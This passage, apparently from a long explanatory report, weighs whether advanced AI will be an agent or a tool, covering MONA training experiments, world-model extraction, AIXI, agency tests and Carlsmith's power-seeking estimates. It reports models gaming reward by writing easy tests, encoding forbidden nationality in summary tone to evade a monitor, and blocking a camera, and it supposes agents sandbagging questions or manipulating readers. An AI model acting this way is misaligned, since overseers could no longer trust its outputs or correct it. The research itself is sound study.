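In one of the three test environments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It received one reward if the tests were valid and correct, and another if the program passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were too easy, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its programs passed these but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA received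 less reward in training but wrote better programs.

In the second environment, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the sign of their cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time, so the model could score better by hiding the nationality in the rewritten version.

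Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application listed her as Welsh, the summary described her debts as very low compared with her income. When only her nationality was changed to English, the summary warned that she had very little money left over. The monitor found no mention of nationality in either summary. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and its decisions didn't change when the researchers changed the nationality.

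This is also evidence against relying on the simulator view for such models. If a model merely continued each document plausibly, there would be no particular reason to expect it to write a summary that it could decode when making a later decision. Training had made the summary and the decision work together.

The third environment was a grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Each box earned 1 point, and each move subtracted 0.01. An intended route of 10 moves would earn 0.9. Blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole might take 25 moves, but it would earn 1.75. Agents with long planning horizons learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't. With less accurate approval scores, the MONA agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to finish the task at all. But even with a lot of noise,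 some horizons were long enough to succeed and short enough to avoid cheating.

The source of the approval mattered more. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers scored the summary based on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. Smuggling returned, because the model could now earn a reward by writing a summary that influenced the copy. Bengio's rule against rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers addresses a similar problem.

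Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state and its immediate scores, so it can still have an incentive to fool the overseer. MONA can't prevent cheating that takes one step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. It also doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't picked up long-term goals in some other way.

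MONA may also make a system less capable. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A human overseer would probably have given it a low score, so MONA would have trained the program not to play it. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. They didn't recommend it for the systems of January 2025, because the possible harm from those was limited. MONA would be worth the loss of ability when people care more about avoiding a disastrous plan they don't understand than about finding a brilliant one.

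### Putting a tool in a loop

Any of these designs can change after release. A simple loop can turn a planner into an agent without changing the planner itself, as Karnofsky accepted about his own program. Bengio now plans to do this with Scientist AI, and Armstrong feared that a tool might recommend it.

The new agent may not be very good. Zhu and colleagues found that base models recover from errors less often than models trained on tasks with many turns, so a planner without that training will probably waste many of its turns in the loop. But this is weak protection, since a clumsy agent can still do harm.

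Conversion also changes the probabilities. Suppose 90 of every 100 tools would be friendly if they remained tools, but users turn half of them into agents by running them in loops, and only 10 of those 50 agents are friendly. That leaves 45 friendly tools and 10 friendly agents. A forecaster who looked only at the systems at release would have expected 90 friendly tools and no agents.

Some researchers build predictors with this use in mind. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls models that learn how the world works a promising way to build agents that can do many tasks. It also notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous, and that even a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose actions, can be seen as containing one.

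### Getting a predictor out of an agent

Karnofsky's method turns an agent into a tool by having it display its plan instead of carrying it out, which works only if there is a plan to display. Many neural networks go straight from observation to action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that some such agents must still contain a predictive model that people can extract just by watching their choices.

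The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, rules that don't change over time, and at least two possible actions. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, sees the whole state, and always makes the same choice in the same situation with the same goal.

The agent also has to be competent at a wide range of goals. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, with n greater than 1, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and P̂ the estimate that people extract from the agent. Then

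|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a perfect agent and an event with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 with 51 sub-goals and at most 0.01 with 5,001. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one needs about twice as many sub-goals to guarantee the same maximum error.

The method offers the agent a choice of bets. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp with a probability of 70%, but the questioner doesn't know this. She gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can turn left first and then have the lamp light at most k times in 100 presses, or turn right first and then have it light more than k times. A good agent chooses the more likely result, so it turns right for every k up to 69 and left from 70 onwards. By watching only the agent's first move for different values of k, the questioner learns that the probability is about 70% without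 seeing the lamp.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on agents in an invented world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's condition, but the estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove separately that even a perfect such agent need not reveal anything about the probabilities, because the same choices can be best whatever the probabilities are. MONA agents don't clearly belong in this group, since the overseer's approval can teach them to pursue distant results.

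*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the conditions, so the result also covers agents that choose partly at random, if δ is below one half, and agents that see only part of the state. It also shows that an agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original statement requires.

An extracted model would make predictions without having the agent's goals, and people could use it as a tool or to check the agent's plans. Richens and colleagues hope the model could help with safety, because it gets more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks. But the guarantee of accuracy is weakest for rare events. If an accident has a probability of one in 10,000 and n is 51, the error can be as large as 0.002, or 20 times the probability itself. The agent might therefore have no useful information about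 the accident that people most want to prevent.

It would also be impossible to question an agent about every state of a large system. The world in the experiment has 2,000 probabilities to estimate (20 × 5 × 20), but a machine with 100 on-off switches has 2^100 states. The theorem also shows only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The agent must also do its best on the questions. An agent that recognised the procedure and wanted to hide something could deliberately choose badly on a few goals. This would break the theorem's condition, but the people questioning it might not notice, because they would need to know the right answers already to spot the bad choices.

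## The case that the question has no definite answer

A simple loop can turn a planner into an agent, and people can sometimes extract a predictor from an agent by watching its choices. If the same machinery can be an agent or a tool, it may be a mistake to ask how likely each is. Some participants in the online debate think researchers need many more scientific insights before they can make such predictions precisely.

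The short answer in favour of agents already includes part of this argument, since it relies on agents having an exact mathematical model, AIXI, that tools lack. But an exact model of a perfect agent may not help classify a real machine.

### What AIXI defines

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It chooses its action at step k by the rule

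a_k = arg max_(a_k) Σ_(o_k r_k) … max_(a_m) Σ_(o_m r_m) (r_k + … + r_m) × W,

where W is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over every program q for which U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m.

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and m is AIXI's last step. Each program q is a guess at how the world works. U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and the condition on q keeps only the programs that would respond to those actions with exactly those observations and rewards. The length of q in bits is ℓ(q), and each extra bit halves a program's weight. As *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains, AIXI learns by eliminating programs that conflict with what has happened so far.

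W is therefore the weight of one possible history, including its future. The sums add up the rewards in all possible futures, with each future's rewards multiplied by its weight. Each "max" assumes AIXI will also choose the best action at that later step. The "arg max" at the front picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose AIXI has pressed a red button ten times and received a coin each time. A 100-bit program might describe a world where the button always pays, and a 120-bit program might describe one where it pays ten times and then stops. Both fit the evidence, but the shorter program has about a million (2^20) times the weight. If these were the only two programs, AIXI would be almost certain that pressing the button again would produce an eleventh coin.

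No computer can run this rule exactly. AIXI also considers only computable programs and isn't computable itself, so it can't treat itself as part of the world. It could learn that a hammer breaks a vase, but it would have no proper way to represent the hammer breaking its own processor. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes both problems and points to a recent extension in which the agent can reason about worlds that contain other agents like itself.

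The formula also leaves out where the reward comes from and whether earning it is good for anyone. No real machine is AIXI, so a forecaster would still need a rule for deciding how closely a machine must resemble it to count as an agent.

The contrast with tools is smaller than it seems. According to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), AIXI combines Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction with a theory of how to choose actions. Removing the second theory leaves an ideal predictor that is defined as exactly as AIXI and makes the fewest mistakes on average across all computable worlds. The Bayesian posterior is a similar ideal for Bengio's Scientist AI.

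Pure prediction has a formal ideal, but nobody has written a formula for a report that leaves its readers well informed.

### A measure of intelligence that scores actions

Shane Legg and Hutter used the same mathematics to define intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their score for a system π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where μ is a task, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to earn in it. The score is an average over all computable tasks, with more weight on simple ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score.

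A program that prints excellent predictions about chemistry regardless of its input would earn a reward only by luck in a task that rewards pressing the left of two buttons. A much simpler program that tries both buttons and sticks with the one that earns a reward would do better, and the same is true in a huge number of other tasks. The measure treats every output as an action and every success as a reward, so a system that isn't trying to earn rewards will usually score badly no matter how much knowledge it contains.

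Someone who adopts this definition has nearly decided that the most intelligent system will be an agent before looking at evidence. People can also reject the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decision making but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor (preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data) to justify favouring simple tasks.

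The measure still influences forecasts. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, place human-level AI and superintelligence on a scale of Legg-Hutter intelligence whose upper end is AIXI, so progress along the scale is progress towards an ideal agent. They say they don't use the score literally. In practice, they count a system as superintelligent if, on virtually all tasks, it reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology.

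A system that only displayed its results could meet that standard for designing a drug or proving a theorem, but not for running a company, unless the people who followed its advice counted as part of the system. How agentic a superintelligence has to be therefore depends partly on which tasks the standard includes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether intelligence requires agency at all.

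### Why "maximises a utility function" doesn't help

Whether a system maximises a utility function can't distinguish agents from tools, because every system maximises one. Any system perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 if the system does exactly what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise. Karnofsky granted as much about Google Maps in 2012.

Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C. Someone could describe it as wanting the room at 20°C, just as they could say a rock wants to roll downhill. Even more trivially, a reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is then equally good.

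Asking whose goals a system has doesn't help decide whether it is an agent or a tool. One proposal is that an agent has its own goals and a tool has goals that somebody else gave it. But people are agents, and evolution gave them many of their goals. A programmer could also give the same utility function to a system called an agent or to one called a tool.

Coherence arguments seem to offer something firmer. They start from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s about choices between gambles. Suppose a chooser's preferences meet four conditions:

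- It can compare any two gambles.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which it prefers.

Then some utility function exists such that the chooser always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

According to these arguments, breaking the conditions is also costly. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original fruit and three pennies fewer. By this reasoning, a capable system should avoid such losses, so it will act as though it maximised a utility function.

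This is a good argument about a system that already cares about fruit and pennies, but it doesn't show that a system cares about anything in the world. A calculator never trades, so it never loses money by trading in circles. Its behaviour fits a utility function about its own output, such as one that rewards printing 4 after "2 + 2", and the theorem doesn't rule out such functions. The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce preferences that meet the four conditions. Training might push a system toward such preferences if it often punishes this kind of waste.

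Even the first condition is less secure than it looks. Suppose a system can't rank a day at the beach against a concert, though it prefers a beach day with ice cream to one without. It might swap the beach day with ice cream for the concert, then the concert for a plain beach day, and end up worse off. But it can keep anyone from exploiting it this way by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything it ranks lower, even though it still can't compare the beach with the concert.

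Coherence arguments give some reason to expect a system that trades and plans for things in the world to become more consistent about them, but they can't establish whether a given system trades and plans in this way.

### Better tests

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask which description predicts a system's behaviour better. A "device" responds to its inputs by a rule, and an "agent" pursues a goal. Starting from even odds,

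P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the behaviour averaged over possible agents, and M_d is the same average over possible devices.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's possible goals were the four balloons, while a device chose each move from its last move and whatever was in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by about 900 to one. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent, because simple reactions would rarely have got it there.

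By this test, a system can be an agent without planning. AlphaGo's policy network picks a move directly from the position, and a full mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of numbers. The description "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter and predicts the moves well. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "heat the room when it's cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature".

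Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that if we look only at what a system does, we can mistake luck for purpose. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

In their example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It goes the way it intends 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so heading right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time, and heading left 30%. If someone changes the setup so the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, these figures swap. A mouse that learns about the change and starts heading left is an agent.

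Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat by itself isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count the process of reinforcement learning as an agent but generally not the finished policy, which stays fixed after training.

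MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. They take a possible goal and ask how much better it predicts the system's choices than random guessing does. For a single choice D in situation s, the score is

the average of log π(D | s) − log(1/N),

where N is the number of options and π is the best prediction from a family of models. The models all pursue the goal, but with different degrees of skill, and are otherwise as random as possible.

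Suppose another mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also predicts 80%, so the average of log π is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, and the difference is a score of 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since it is just as predictable.)

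The test avoids the trivial utility functions by letting researchers measure goals about the world, such as where the cheese ends up, and leave out goals about the system's own actions. It also scores any goal the system can't affect as zero. But researchers must choose which goals to measure, and if they overlook the one the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition on conceptual and technical grounds, also finds problems with searching for goals inside a model, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

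Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition requires a choice by the observer, and they call the set of choices a reference frame. For example, an observer could treat a person feeling their way with a stick as one system that includes the stick, or as a person using a separate object. The argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

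Calling the choice of reference frame arbitrary seems too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference: a passenger asleep on a train is still relative to the train but moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the ground. Police can still fine speeding drivers because everyone has agreed to measure a car's speed against the road. If agency is similar, forecasters only need to agree on a frame that suits their purpose.

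These are all tests for agents. One forum proposal, "goal agnosticism", tries to define something close to a tool. A system is goal agnostic if nobody can usefully describe it as having unconditional preferences about the world outside it, and if a random sample of its behaviour has only a negligible chance of being a strong optimiser that resists correction.

A calculator qualifies as goal agnostic because it turns inputs into outputs and nothing else affects how it does so. An idle rock also qualifies, so goal agnosticism describes a way tools might be safe, not what makes them useful. "Negligible" should also be defined with a number. If one reply in a million came from a dangerous optimiser, a service that gave a billion replies a day would give a thousand such replies daily.

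### One model in a chat window and in a scaffold

Suppose an online shop's payment page stops working. The owner pastes the error message into a chat window, and a language model suggests a fix, which she can apply or ignore. When the page breaks again the next month, she uses the same model in a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands on the shop's server, returns the results and calls the model again until a test purchase succeeds. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, are the same in both cases.

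By the ordinary definitions, the first arrangement is a tool and the second is an agent. None of the researchers applied their tests to this case, but the tests would probably give the following results.

| Test | Chat window | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Close, since "continues the text like a helpful expert" and "wants to help" predict much the same reply | Probably an agent, since "wants the page to work" predicts many different commands |
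| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent, unless its training counts as part of it | Depends on whether adapting within one session counts |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Zero for fixing the page if the owner ignores the reply, and otherwise low | Higher for fixing the page |
| Abel and colleagues | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |
| Goal agnosticism | Roughly satisfied | Roughly satisfied by the model, but probably not by the whole system |

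The second row is the hardest to settle. Suppose somebody changes the server so that the restart command shuts it down. In the chat window, the model will still recommend a restart, but in the scaffold it will try one, read that the server is down, and do something else. If each command counts as a separate trial, the model has adapted. But its weights haven't changed, so someone could also say that it followed a single fixed policy that already included what to do if a restart failed.

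The owner could get much the same behaviour from the chat window by doing the scaffold's job herself, running each command and pasting the result back in. The two cases would probably come out the same under Kenton and colleagues' test, which is based on adaptation, regardless of who carries out the commands. But they differ for someone worried about an agent acting before anybody can object, because in the chat window nothing happens until the owner runs the command.

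The difference in the third row comes partly from the number of choices the model makes. With one choice between two replies, a model that picks the helpful one can score at most 0.69. With 20 such choices in the scaffold, it can score 20 × 0.69, or about 14. The higher score means there is more evidence of a goal, but the model may not pursue that goal any more strongly at each step. MacDermott and colleagues also warn against measuring a language model's goals about the text it produces. A model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt would get the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly that text.

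The last row depends on where people draw the boundary. The forum proposal classifies most models trained only to predict text as goal agnostic, much as the simulator view does. It classifies models trained on people's ratings less confidently, and it excludes systems trained by reinforcement learning on rare or distant rewards. According to the proposal, people can also build a system with goals around a model that has none. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how closely today's scaffolds match AIXI's way of planning, and how far reinforcement learning has already taught models to make decisions without a scaffold.

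Some of these disagreements disappear once people say whether they mean the model or the whole arrangement. If they mean the whole arrangement, several of the tests support calling the scaffold an agent, and none clearly rules it out. The disagreement about adapting within a session would remain, because it comes from the definition.

### Fixing a test in advance

As early as 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings wrote that the term "agent" "defies attempts to produce a single universally accepted definition". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes them and responds by offering a practical vocabulary for AI systems, without trying to settle what agency really is.

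A probability that advanced AI will be an agent can be as meaningful as a chance of rain if forecasters decide what counts as an agent before they see the system. "Rain" is vague too, since nobody can say exactly when mist becomes drizzle. American weather forecasters can still give a 70% chance of rain because they have agreed to count at least a hundredth of an inch of water. The rule is somewhat arbitrary, but it lets people check the forecast the next day.

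One possible rule would apply to the first AI that a named panel judges to be better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. It would consider the AI as customers use it over the following six months. The system would include the model, its scaffold and any programs it can run, but no people.

The panel would draw 1,000 tasks at random from the system's records, giving each task a chance of selection in proportion to the computing power it used. Otherwise millions of trivial questions would swamp a few projects that ran for months. It would then ask two questions about each task:

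1. Did the system change anything outside itself, other than by displaying an answer, without a person approving that change first?
2. If testers repeat the task in a copy of the environment where one of the system's actions no longer works, does it find another way to the same result?

A task counts as agent work if the system both acts and adapts, as tool work if it doesn't act, and as neither if it acts but doesn't adapt, like a thermostat. The system is an agent if more than half of the sampled tasks are agent work, a tool if more than half are tool work, and otherwise neither.

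Under this rule, Google Maps is a tool, and a self-driving car that finds a way around a blocked road is an agent. The shop owner's model is a tool in the chat window and an agent in the scaffold. A corrigible AI that acts first and accepts correction later is an agent, while one that asks a person to approve every action is a tool. The rule also works for a large collection of services, because it involves counting tasks instead of programs.

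People could try to get round the panel's test by having an employee approve every action without reading it, which would make an agent look like a tool. To catch this, the panel could add some obviously bad actions to the queue and disregard the approvals of anyone who let them through. The panel would also need access to private records, which companies might refuse, so forecasters should decide beforehand what happens if it can't reach a verdict.

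A more serious limitation is that the rule ignores hidden goals. A system that only answers questions, but words its answers to manipulate its readers, would count as a tool. This has little effect on a forecast of what people will build, but an estimate of P(friendly | tool) based on the same rule must include manipulative tools along with honest ones.

Some people may not need the words "agent" and "tool". Someone who mainly worries that nobody will be able to switch the system off can directly forecast how often it would interfere if testers tried to shut it down halfway through a task.

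## What forecasters said and what has been built since 2012

Forecasters have rarely said in advance how their predictions about agents should be tested. The best-known estimate is a probability of 80%, given in 2021, and people have argued since then about exactly which outcome it referred to.

### Carlsmith's 80%

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, examined the fear that AI systems will permanently take power away from people. His argument is about "APS" systems, which have advanced capabilities, make plans and are strategically aware.

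An advanced system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. A planning system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The system is strategically aware if its model can predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if the system got more computing power or stopped people from switching it off. AlphaGo makes plans but isn't strategically aware, because its model covers only a Go board.

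Carlsmith gave each step of the argument a probability, assuming that the steps before it were true:

| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
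| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% |

These numbers multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. He warned that the numbers were unstable. The total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for each step.

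Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly in his 80% estimate. If people will buy tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, he counts that as an incentive to make flammable tables, even if everyone would prefer fireproof ones. So companies could have a strong incentive to build APS systems without wanting planning or strategic awareness. Both might appear as by-products of making a system more sophisticated, or because the cheapest way to train a capable system produces them. His main reason for the 80%, though, was that planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many of the tasks people want done.

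Carlsmith assigned most of the remaining 20% to the possibility that planning agents aren't very useful after all. A collection of specialised systems might do the work, as Drexler expects, or neural networks might do it without planning in the relevant sense. Carlsmith was wary of his own feeling that certain tasks obviously need a planner. He also noted that the AI systems of 2021 mostly lacked planning or strategic awareness, which might indicate what kind of system would matter economically.

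The 80% differs from P(agent) in several ways. Carlsmith counts a system that can only answer questions as an agentic planner if it chooses its answers in pursuit of an objective, but anyone who classifies systems by whether they act without permission would call it a tool. A delivery robot that finds its way around a blocked road is an agent in the ordinary sense, but it isn't an APS system, since it has no model of power over people. An incentive to build APS systems also doesn't mean that they will do most of the work. Carlsmith expected other kinds of AI to play a key part in the economy whether or not that incentive exists, and to be practically the only kinds only in the 20% of cases where it doesn't.

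### Twelve reviewers

Twelve people, including philosophers, AI safety researchers and forecasters, reviewed the argument and gave their own probabilities. The table below shows their figures for two of the premises and the whole argument, starting with those who thought strong incentives most likely.

| Reviewer | Strong incentives to build APS systems | Much harder to build safe ones | Existential catastrophe by 2070 |
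|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 75% | 65% |
| Lifland | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Aschenbrenner | 80% | 40% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 80% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Tarsney | 80% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 80% | 30% | 2% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 65% | 12% |
| Nanda | 50% | 70% | 9% |
| Anonymous 1 | 50% | 80% | 2% |
| Anonymous 2 | 50% | none given | under 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 20% | 0.1% | 0.00002% |
| Soares | none given | 95%, without assuming strong incentives | over 77% |

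The median figure for strong incentives is 80%, the same as Carlsmith's, and the mean is 67%. Some of the spread may come from the definition of APS systems, which the second anonymous reviewer was hesitant about. Thorstad and Garfinkel both wanted a clearer account of planning.

Estimates of whether companies will have strong incentives to build such systems had little to do with how worried the reviewers were. Four reviewers gave the same 80% as Carlsmith, and all four put the risk of catastrophe below his estimate. The first anonymous reviewer put the chance of strong incentives at only 50% but was more pessimistic than almost anyone about building safe systems.

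### Was 80% too low?

Yudkowsky cited Carlsmith's figure years later in the comments on *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, an essay by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He used it as an example of a respectable estimate that looked absurd in retrospect, and described it as an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI.

Another commenter replied that this was false, because a strong incentive to build something doesn't mean somebody is trying to build it, and APS systems are a much narrower category than agentic AI. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The commenter's own estimate for Carlsmith's premise was about 90%.

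That still seemed too low to a third participant, who offered to bet on it and argued that the premise had already come true if a strong incentive means that companies spend more than $1 billion a year trying to build such systems. The commenter who had said 90% agreed that people would very probably pay more than $50 billion for a strong APS system, but didn't want to count cases where companies wanted one only after human intellectual labour was obsolete. That could happen if some other kind of AI was surprisingly better by the time anyone could build an APS system. For example, it might do nearly all intellectual work without modelling what it would gain from having power over people. On further thought, the commenter said the figure might be more like 95%.

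Most of the gap between 80% and 95% could therefore come from the wording. One participant was surprised that Carlsmith had said so little about what would count as "strong".

The change also matters less to Carlsmith's conclusion than the argument over it suggests, since replacing 80% with 95% raises his original total only from 5.1% to 6.1%. Yudkowsky's more serious complaint was about the method, which he calls the multiple stage fallacy. Someone who splits a prediction into many steps, and is reluctant to give any step a very high probability, will get a low total whatever the truth is. If all six steps had a 95% chance, the total would be 74%, but a cautious person who wrote 80% for each would get 26%. Carlsmith had acknowledged this danger in 2021. As a check, he tried a three-step version, which also came to about 5%, although he had deliberately made the two versions consistent.

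### A survey of experts

Carlsmith's reviewers were a small group who had thought a great deal about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of a wider group. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Fewer than a tenth were safety researchers, and most of those came through a single fellowship in Cambridge.

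The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had developed the statements from 42 interviews with AI experts, using a language model to pick out the main objections to worrying about AI. He defined AGI as AI that is better at science, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists.

Of the respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives", and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. Industry staff were the most inclined to expect tools, with an average rating of 3.50, compared with 3.09 among academics and 2.57 among safety researchers.

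Field concluded that experts fall into two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. People who expected tools tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. People who expected drives to emerge tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

These clusters group beliefs that go together, and they don't show that the experts formed two opposing camps. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that level, answers to one question account for only about 6% of the variation in answers to the other. Ratings of the statement about tools also had a standard deviation of 1.07, whereas an even split between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" would have given 2. Fewer than a third of respondents can have chosen either extreme, so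 many experts seem to have had no firm view.

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Field takes this to mean that explaining those ideas would help. It might, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so the survey can't show which came first.

A bigger problem for anyone interested in friendly AI is that the two clusters combine the question of whether an AI is an agent with the separate question of whether people can control it. Someone who expects advanced AI to be an agent that people can control fits neither cluster, yet that is what most people who hope for a friendly agent have in mind.

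### The missing number

None of these figures is the probability that advanced AI will be an agent if it is friendly. Field reports how many people agreed with a statement, which isn't a probability. People might all agree that something will happen even if each of them gives it only a 60% chance.

Carlsmith comes closest, though his figures bear on the reverse question of how likely agents are to be friendly. If people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to, his remaining four figures imply a 10% chance of the catastrophe he describes, and so a 90% chance of avoiding it. A world that avoided that catastrophe could still suffer terribly from its AI. A dictator might use obedient agents to stay in power, or agents might do a few hundred billion dollars of damage without disempowering anyone. The 90% also applies to the whole world rather than to any one agent, and Carlsmith gives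 no matching figure for a world that builds only tools. Without one, his numbers aren't enough to work out what share of friendly AI would be agents.

The short answer in favour of agents does address P(agent | friendly), but it comes without a number.

### How the 2012 predictions looked in 2023

By 2023 millions of people had used ChatGPT, and some forum writers revisited the 2012 debate to see who had been right. One thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because a single language model could do far more things than supporters of tools had expected, yet was "extremely non-agentic". The writer would have guessed that a system needed to be an agent to become so generally capable. But on rereading Karnofsky, the writer found that Karnofsky had mostly argued that AI needn't be an agent, and language models seemed to support that.

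Another participant disagreed, saying that companies were heading towards the sort of agents MIRI had worried about and that only coordination would stop them. The participant promised to admit to having been very wrong if, in another five years, the most general systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take a long series of actions without people in the loop or to keep learning as they went.

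One person who replied to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the generative AI boom, but thought Gwern's prediction was winning in the end. The reply argued that people were already turning language models into agents as fast as they could because it was so lucrative.

All of these judgements were reasonable in 2023, partly because they were about different claims. Karnofsky had said that a general AI could exist as a tool, and ChatGPT was good evidence that he was right. Gwern had said that tools would lose to agents once the agents were good enough, and in 2023 agents weren't yet good enough to test this.

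A commenter on *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* suggested a good rule for judging forecasts. People deserve credit for clear predictions they made before the event, but their saying later that everyone should have known is no further evidence. By that rule, Gwern deserves a good deal of credit for the commercial prediction. The claim that agents would also be more intelligent is harder to judge, since much of what language models know came from predicting text.

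### What has been built since

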